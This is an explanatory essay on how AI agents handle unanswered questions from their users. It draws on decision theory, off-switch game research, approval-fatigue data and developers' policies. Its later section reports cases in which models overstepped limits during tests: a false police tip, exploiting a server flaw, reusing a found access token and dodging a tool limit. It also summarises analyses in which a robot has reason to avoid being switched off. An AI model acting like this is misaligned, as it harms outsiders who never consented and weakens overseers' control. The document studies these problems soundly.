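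*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* poses a dilemma for personalised predictors. If there is good evidence of what the patient wanted, doctors and relatives can use it directly, and if there isn't, the model has nothing relevant to learn from. This seems to overlook a third possibility, that years of messages contain evidence no relative has time to find. Anna's agent, for example, could search ten years of her email for the name of the building in the videos.

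Earp and colleagues concede that nobody can fully check a prediction about a patient who has lost capacity. Even patients who recover may not give the answer they would have given before. Anna, by contrast, will come home, so her agent can record its guess, leave the folder alone, and later compare the guess with her answer.

Even an accurate predictor would not settle who should decide. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what the patient would have chosen from the moral claim that others should follow that choice. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the use of predictors, but a common theme was that surrogates should determine how decisions are made.

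Earp and colleagues discuss a proposal that would avoid much of this dispute. While the patient is still well, a predictor could draft instructions for future treatment for the patient to correct and approve. Similarly, before Anna leaves, her agent could show her a list of what it would do about each subscription if it couldn't reach her. Once she had approved the list, the agent would be following an instruction and would not need to interpret her silence.

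### Assistance games

In AI research, an assistance game is a formal model in which a person and a machine both pursue the person's goal, but only the person knows what it is. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced it in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". The machine starts with a probability for each goal the person might have. It then multiplies each probability by the chance that someone with that goal would behave as the person did, and rescales the results so that they add up to 100 per cent.

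Suppose the agent sees that Anna opened the video folder last month. The agent assumes that she would open it in a given month with probability 0.6 if she still needed the videos and 0.05 if she didn't.

- Still needs them: 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06
- Does not need them: 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045
- Chance that she needs them: 0.06 ÷ 0.105 = 57 per cent

One visit to the folder raises the chance that Anna needs it from 10 to 57 per cent. But if she likes browsing old projects, and would have opened the folder with probability 0.3 even without needing it, the visit raises the chance to only 18 per cent. The difference comes entirely from the agent's assumption about her habits, since it saw the same behaviour in both cases.

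The method therefore needs a realistic account of how the person's wishes affect her behaviour. It must also include her actual wish among the possibilities and allow for any change in that wish. Silence is a kind of behaviour too, and to learn from it the agent needs an estimate of how often Anna ignores questions when she agrees and how often she ignores them when she doesn't. A benefits office would need the same kind of information to work out the error rate among silent people.

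### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) applies this approach to a single decision. A robot can act without giving the human a chance to stop it, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. If *U* is the value of the action to the human, the options are worth:

- act regardless: the average of *U*
- switch off: 0
- let the human decide: the average of *U* or 0, whichever is larger in each case

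Letting the human decide is never worth less than the other two options if the human always stops harmful actions and allows useful ones. In Anna's case, deleting the folder without asking her is worth 0.9 × £10 − 0.1 × £200 = −£11. Letting her decide is worth 0.9 × £10 = £9, because she keeps the £10 saving whenever she wants it and avoids every £200 loss.

The result holds only if the robot is uncertain what the human wants and the human is at least somewhat rational. If the robot is certain that an action is worth £10 and expects the human to stop it by mistake 5 per cent of the time, letting the human decide is worth only £9.50, so the robot has a reason to go ahead regardless. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot never disables its off switch when the human is fully rational, but that when the human is less rational, the robot leaves the switch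 alone only if it is uncertain what the human wants. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of human error and criticises the simpler patterns in the original paper as unrealistic.

The game also assumes that the human sees the proposal. If Anna is out of reach, "letting her decide" has the same result as deleting the folder immediately. The next table gives the chance that Anna wants a deletion she has not stopped, assuming that she never stops one she wants.

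| Share of unwanted deletions that she stops | Chance that an unstopped deletion is wanted |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 90% |
| 50% | 94.7% |
| 90% | 98.9% |
| 100% | 100% |

If she stops none, her failure to object adds nothing to the agent's original 90 per cent.

A person who sees a proposal may still lack the information to judge it. In 2024 Garber and colleagues studied this problem in the partially observable off-switch game, a version in which the machine knows things that the human doesn't. They found that even a machine helping a perfectly rational human should sometimes avoid being switched off, because the human might stop a useful action for lack of information. They also found that adding limited communication can make the machine leave even fewer decisions to the human. The law of ratification addresses the same problem by making the principal's approval depend on her knowing the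 material facts.

### Reading wishes from the state of the world

An agent can also learn what a person wants from how they have left things. Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2019, using the example of a robot that enters a room and finds a vase in its way. If the person who lives there didn't mind breaking vases, this one would probably be broken already, so the robot can infer without being told that it should walk round it.

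This works only if the person has been acting in the room for some time and the robot knows what the room would probably look like if the person had not cared. For example, Anna probably values the videos if she has copied them by hand to three successive laptops, but their survival is very weak evidence of what she wants if the storage service copied them automatically.

It is easy to mistake neglect for choice here, much as Ruth Keller's benefits office mistook her son's out-of-date address for his real one.

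### Whether to ask, wait or act

Anna's agent can now compare its options. Answering a question takes attention she values at 50p, and she answers half of the questions the agent sends, whether or not she wants the deletion. Her answers are always right, and the agent follows them. Keeping the folder has a value of zero.

| What the agent does | Calculation | Average value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deletes at once | 0.9 × £10 − 0.1 × £200 | −£11 |
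| Asks, and keeps the folder if she is silent | 0.5 × 0.9 × £10 − £0.50 | £4 |
| Asks, and deletes if she is silent; she stops 50% of unwanted deletions in time | 0.9 × £10 − 0.1 × 0.5 × £200 − £0.50 | −£1.50 |
| Asks, and deletes if she is silent; she stops 90% of unwanted deletions in time | 0.9 × £10 − 0.1 × 0.1 × £200 − £0.50 | £6.50 |

(The 50p is charged for every question, since even an ignored message takes some attention.)

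Acting on silence is better than keeping the folder only if Anna stops more than 77.5 per cent of unwanted deletions. Her replies alone stop 50 per cent. The agent could announce the deletion and wait another week, but that would be enough only if Anna caught more than 55 per cent of the unwanted deletions she had not replied about. Someone hiking without a phone signal would catch none of them.

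Equivalently, when Anna hasn't answered, deleting the folder is worthwhile only if the chance that she needs it is below £10 ÷ (£10 + £200), or about 4.8 per cent. The agent initially put that chance at 10 per cent, so it can delete the folder only if her silence more than halves that estimate.

A better prediction could make asking unnecessary, but deleting the folder at once beats asking and waiting only if the agent is more than 97.3 per cent sure that the principal wants it gone. The medical predictors were right 70 to 80 per cent of the time. Their task was different, but their accuracy is still a reason to doubt an agent that reports confidence above 97.3 per cent without having tested its predictions against the principal's later answers.

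Sending a second message is often an easier improvement. If Anna is as likely to answer it as the first, asking up to twice and keeping the folder if she answers neither is worth £6, almost as much as acting on silence when she stops 90 per cent of mistakes. A second message doesn't help if she has no signal, because she won't see either one.

Waiting can be the worse choice if delay does harm. Suppose an unanswered question also led to a £30 charge whenever Anna would have wanted the folder deleted. Asking and waiting would then be worth −£9.50, and acting on silence would be better even if she stopped only half of the unwanted deletions. Like the neighbour with the leaking flat, the agent would have a reason to go ahead without her answer.

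The agent may also be able to make the action less risky. If it moves the folder to a free recycle bin that keeps files for 60 days, and retrieving them costs Anna £20 worth of trouble, moving it at once is worth £7. Asking first and moving it if she doesn't reply is worth £7.50, even if she stops only half of the unwanted moves, as long as she gets home before the bin is emptied.

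## What AI agents do when nobody answers

Anna Reid's agent could calculate whether to ask because the example gave every probability. The agents people use in 2026 mostly follow settings a developer chose, and those settings differ in whether the agent stops working when a question goes unanswered.

### Which actions wait for an answer

Anthropic has published the most detail on what an agent does when its user doesn't answer. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original default for Claude Code, its programming agent, which asked for approval before running a command or changing a file. If the user didn't answer, the command didn't run. Users who disliked the prompts could confine the agent to a sealed-off part of the computer. They could also switch off every prompt, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations.

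On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a separate program called a classifier now checks each action. It is meant to block anything irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment, and Claude takes all other actions without asking the user. After a block, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude goes back to asking for approval. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on those plans.

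According to besthub.dev's *Claude Code Auto Mode Eliminates Manual Approvals*, the same number of blocks ends the session when Claude Code runs unattended, with nobody to ask.

Anthropic applied the new default to subscribers who stayed silent. Those who had never chosen a setting saw a notice in the product, and their new sessions started in auto mode unless they changed the setting. They could switch back with a keystroke, so missing the notice did little harm by itself.

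Other developers have made different choices. Operator, a browsing agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, paused on sensitive websites such as email if the user became inactive or left the page. According to Google's 2025 documentation for developers who connect their own software to its coding agent, Jules, the agent drew up a plan and started work without waiting for approval unless the developer had required it.

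| Product and setting | When it applies | What happens if nobody answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, manual approval | Default until August 2026 | The action waits |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Default for individual and team plans since August 2026 | Actions the classifier allows go ahead; after repeated blocks, the next one waits |
| Claude Code, auto mode, unattended | If the user chooses it | After repeated blocks, the session ends |
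| Claude Code, prompts switched off | If the user chooses it | Everything goes ahead |
| Operator (2025) | Default on sensitive sites | The agent pauses |
| Jules, through other software (2025) | Default | The plan goes ahead |

### Approving without reading

Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that people had stopped reading the prompts. Users approved 97 per cent of them, but like South Africa's 98 per cent acceptance rate for completed tax assessments, that alone proves little. Most commands are harmless, and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them. But the same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude showed them before starting work, so they did object when they cared about the question and could follow it.

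An experiment gives more direct evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring.

The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times (13.6 per cent), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

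The classifier let through only six of the commands that the testers refused. Using both checks would therefore have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, and 110 would still have got through.

These results also show how little an approval reveals. Suppose one command in 100 is dangerous, and users approve 97 per cent of safe commands and, like the testers, 86.4 per cent of dangerous ones. Of 10,000 commands:

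- Dangerous and approved: 100 × 0.864 = 86
- Safe and approved: 9,900 × 0.97 = 9,603
- Share of approved commands that are dangerous: 86 ÷ 9,689 = 0.9 per cent

The user's approval lowered the chance of danger only from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent. A benefits office learns similarly little from silence when people with wrong bills are almost as likely to stay silent as everyone else.

The testers had no files of their own at risk, so they may have read less carefully than a developer working on a company's live database. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits if people let it run longer. In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. These figures agree with the test results but are weaker evidence, because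 users chose their own settings and people who approve by hand may do different work.

The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant requests to click "OK" do not produce safe behaviour, but points out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands still got through the classifier. One likely cause, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, is that the classifier may allow a risky action when the user's intent is ambiguous. A classifier can recognise a command that wipes a disk more easily than tell whether Anna still needs a particular folder.

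By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had given standing approval for some commands by writing a rule that let them run without a prompt. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Auto mode ignores the broadest ones because they would let commands skip the classifier.

### When users interrupt and when the agent asks

Someone who doesn't approve each step can still watch and step in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured both habits in Claude Code before auto mode became the default. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 per cent. Yet interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 per cent of turns to around 9 per cent. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops,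 finishes or the user interrupts.)

Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users actively monitor the agent instead of approving every step. That is plausible, but experienced users may also set longer tasks, which leave more time for an interruption in each turn. An interruption shows that somebody was watching that turn, but not whether anybody was watching the other 91 per cent. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, which is long enough for a user to attend a meeting while the agent works.

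Claude stopped to ask the user for input more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a sample of 500,000 of these stops, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent). Claude stopped to clarify a vague request in 13 per cent of cases and to get approval for an action in 11 per cent. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. The percentages also rely on Claude's own classification of why it stopped.

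In almost a third of their interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrected something. Some of those users were presumably answering a question the agent should have asked.

### Asking or assuming in experiments

In 2025 Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave AI agents reports of real software bugs, shortened so that important details were missing. The agents were built on four language models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They could ask a simulated user for the missing details, but rarely did unless their instructions encouraged it. They also had trouble telling complete reports from incomplete ones. When they did ask, their performance improved by up to 74 per cent over working without answers.

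In 2026 Nicholas Edwards and Sebastian Schuster used a separate agent to notice gaps. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this setup solved 69.4 per cent of similarly shortened tasks, compared with 61.2 per cent for a single agent that had to both notice the gaps and write the code.

An agent can also ask too many questions. *CONTRA* (2026) compared ways of choosing questions, using agents built on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with at most five questions per task. Methods that left this choice to the model often missed necessary questions. ClarifyGPT, an older method, asked many unnecessary ones. It has the model write several programs from the same request and asks about the points where they behave differently. The paper's own method filters out unnecessary questions and had the best F1 score with all four models.

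F1 combines the share of necessary questions that the agent asks with the share of its questions that are necessary. If a task has four necessary questions, an agent that asks one of them and nothing else scores 0.40, while an agent that asks three of them and two unnecessary ones scores 0.67. Missing a question about a font lowers the score as much as missing one about deleting customer records, so an agent with a good F1 can still make the most serious mistake.

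These studies are hard to compare partly because some tests tell the agent to ask. *ClarEval* (2026) takes clear coding problems, makes them ambiguous, and instructs the agent to ask about anything unclear. *SWE-Clar* (2026) requires agents to clarify how the client will run the software and what its inputs and outputs are. These tests measure how well an agent asks when told to, which may differ from what it does by default.

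The simulated client in *SWE-Clar* also answers every question, and a supervising program checks each answer before the agent sees it. An agent could do very well there and still handle an absent client badly. Researchers could easily test this by making the client ignore half the questions or answer an hour late, then recording whether the agent waits, does other work or guesses.

### Developers' rules on inferred wishes

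On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around faithfulness to human intent. Within limits set by OpenAI, models should serve what people value, and instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of those values. OpenAI's reason is that more capable models need judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. Anna's agent could therefore infer that she wants duplicate files removed, but the principle doesn't settle how sure the agent must be when she hasn't answered.

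The September 2025 version had a more concrete rule for agents working alone. Any agreement on what an agent could do by itself had to include a "shutdown timer", a time at which the work stopped unless someone renewed it, so silence ended the agent's authority.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to ask when something is truly ambiguous. It says that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, so Claude should look for a way to ask its question, make its choices clear and reversible, and keep working in the meantime. It adds that pausing is most likely to be worth the time just before a destructive action.

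Claude should also avoid high-stakes actions that its principals would prohibit if asked. If the agent guesses that Anna would object to such an action, it should not go ahead, but guessing that she would agree is not always enough to justify acting.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, puts human control above finishing the task. A model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, so if a rule requires an answer and none comes, the task stays unfinished. THE Journal reported that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027.

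### The October 2026 report on real websites

A good guess about what the user wants does not show that anyone else has agreed to it. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed cases in which its models had acted on other people's websites in ways it had not intended, mostly during tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four types: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, bypassing a fee or access control to reach data, and using link-shortening services to evade a limit in Claude's browsing tool.

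In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder, with a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and added that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the site contained no description of the perpetrator. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

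The police website marked Claude's false tip as spam and never forwarded it. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, nearly 12 weeks later. The police called the delay unacceptable.

*Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, describes other cases. Claude Mythos Preview needed a scientific tool on a university's server, but the tool returned an error. The model extracted code from the server and used a flaw to run its calculation there. Claude Mythos 5 found an access token in the settings file of a local government's map site and used it to query the server directly.

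Anthropic describes most of these cases as "persistence", in which Claude cannot finish a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Nobody had asked the university, the map site's owners or the police, so they had no chance to refuse. One outsider, the operator of the link-shortening service da.gd, noticed and contacted Anthropic.

Anthropic says the real-world effects were minimal. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the company did not publish the number of incidents, the number of records it reviewed or the share of runs affected, so outsiders cannot tell how common such actions are.

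Anthropic notified the government agencies involved and briefed the White House. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour, and it is changing its training. It says its new tooling blocked every case in the report. Anthropic thinks clearer limits in the test instructions might have prevented some of the failures. But it does not rely on clear instructions alone, because users give agents ambiguous tasks every day.

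### How far the comparison with public authorities holds

People may stay silent because they never saw the notice or question. Deanna Amato's letters went to an address she had left, and an AI agent's question can appear in a window that nobody has open. Software can record whether anyone has opened the question, as it can with notices in an online account.

Objecting also takes effort in both cases. A Robodebt recipient needed payslips from years earlier. A Claude Code user can refuse with one key but first has to understand the command, and by the fiftieth prompt few of the testers seem to have tried to understand it. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that agents would get more useful objections if they asked about consequences in plain words.

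The comparison only partly holds for silence becoming approval, because under manual approval Claude Code does not treat an unanswered prompt as approved. The "don't ask again" button is a closer parallel, since one click then covers commands the user has never seen. Sixty-two per cent of Claude Code users had used that button for commands or had switched off permission checks. A developer that counted every later command as approved by the user would repeat Centrelink's mistake, which was to treat people's confirmation of their annual pay as agreement to something else.

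The differences mostly favour the agent's user. Anna chose her agent, can limit what it does and can stop using it, while Ruth Keller has only one benefits office. But some users have less choice. Garner Health, an American company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees.

An agent can also ask within seconds, at almost no cost to the developer, and ask again an hour later, but the user has limited attention for its questions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default.

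Unlike a tax authority, an AI agent cannot create a debt by law, seize a refund or declare its own figure conclusive, and the law doesn't normally treat a principal's silence as approval of an unauthorised act. But the agent can still spend money on a card or delete the only copy of a file, and the file stays lost even if the agent had no authority to delete it.

Outsiders' position is much closer to Ruth's. The Philadelphia police did not choose Claude, could not set its limits and gained nothing from the test. They were worse off than a benefit claimant in that Centrelink at least sent Amato letters, but better off in that nobody claimed their silence bound them to anything. The comparison with Robodebt therefore fits people who may not know that an agent has acted better than it fits the people who pay for agents.

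### Rules for unanswered questions, and what they cost

Suppose Anna's agent takes 1,000 actions a week and she needs half a minute to answer each question it asks. If it asks about every action, she spends over eight hours a week answering, and by then she will have stopped reading the questions. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of the actions taken through its developer service were irreversible. If the agent asked only about irreversible actions, Anna would get eight questions a week at that rate and spend four minutes answering them.

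**An agent can wait before doing anything irreversible and get on with other work.** If Anna takes an hour to answer each of the eight questions and the agent can do nothing else meanwhile, it loses eight hours a week. If it can ask them all in one message, it loses one hour. The agent also has to recognise which actions are irreversible. If it did this as well as Anthropic's classifier recognised dangerous commands, it would miss about one of the eight.

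An agent's question should state what the agent has inferred and what the person could lose. "Delete unused files?" is quick to read but hard to answer well. Anna has the information she needs to answer if the agent writes, "I think you no longer need the site videos. You opened the folder last month, and replacing them would cost about £200. I'll keep them unless you reply." If this takes her 15 seconds longer to read, eight such questions add two minutes to her week.

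An agent should not start a response window until the person has opened the message. This protects someone on a mountain without a signal, but the delay has no fixed end. If Anna is away for a week, her storage plan may renew and cost her £10. The agent should therefore have a fallback that is safe however long she is away, such as keeping the folder. In an emergency, it can take the smallest step that prevents the damage and report what it did.

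Standing approvals should be narrow and should expire. Permission to delete installers from the downloads folder for 30 days is much safer than permission to run any command. But a user with ten such rules gets ten renewal questions a month. If she ignores one, that rule lapses and the agent starts interrupting her about that task again.

**A missing reply should be recorded as a missing reply**, with separate log entries for "approved by the user", "allowed by software" and "no answer". This causes no delays or interruptions. The developer loses some convenient training data and may have to publish a lower approval rate. It can recover some of the data by checking a random sample of unanswered cases, as a benefits office could. At a minute each, five cases a week would take Anna five minutes when she is back at her desk.

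An agent should not treat its user's approval as approval from an outsider. It may use a public website as a person ordinarily would, but it should not send a stranger a form that its user hasn't asked for. If it meets a fee, a login or an error, it should stop and report that. Some tasks will fail as a result, and if the user then has to ask the site's owner for permission, the delay could be days or weeks instead of an hour.

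Developers face the same drawback in testing. They can test form-filling on copies of websites, but according to the Korean summary, tests of web research are hard to reproduce offline, and companies run them on the live internet partly to compare their models with others. As long as Anthropic keeps its evaluations offline, it is less able to make those comparisons.

An agent that submits a form could give outsiders a way to object by identifying itself as software and including an address that reaches whoever runs it. The police could then have asked about the tip in July. Adding this information doesn't delay the user, but some websites will block agents that identify themselves, and the developer will need staff to answer the messages.
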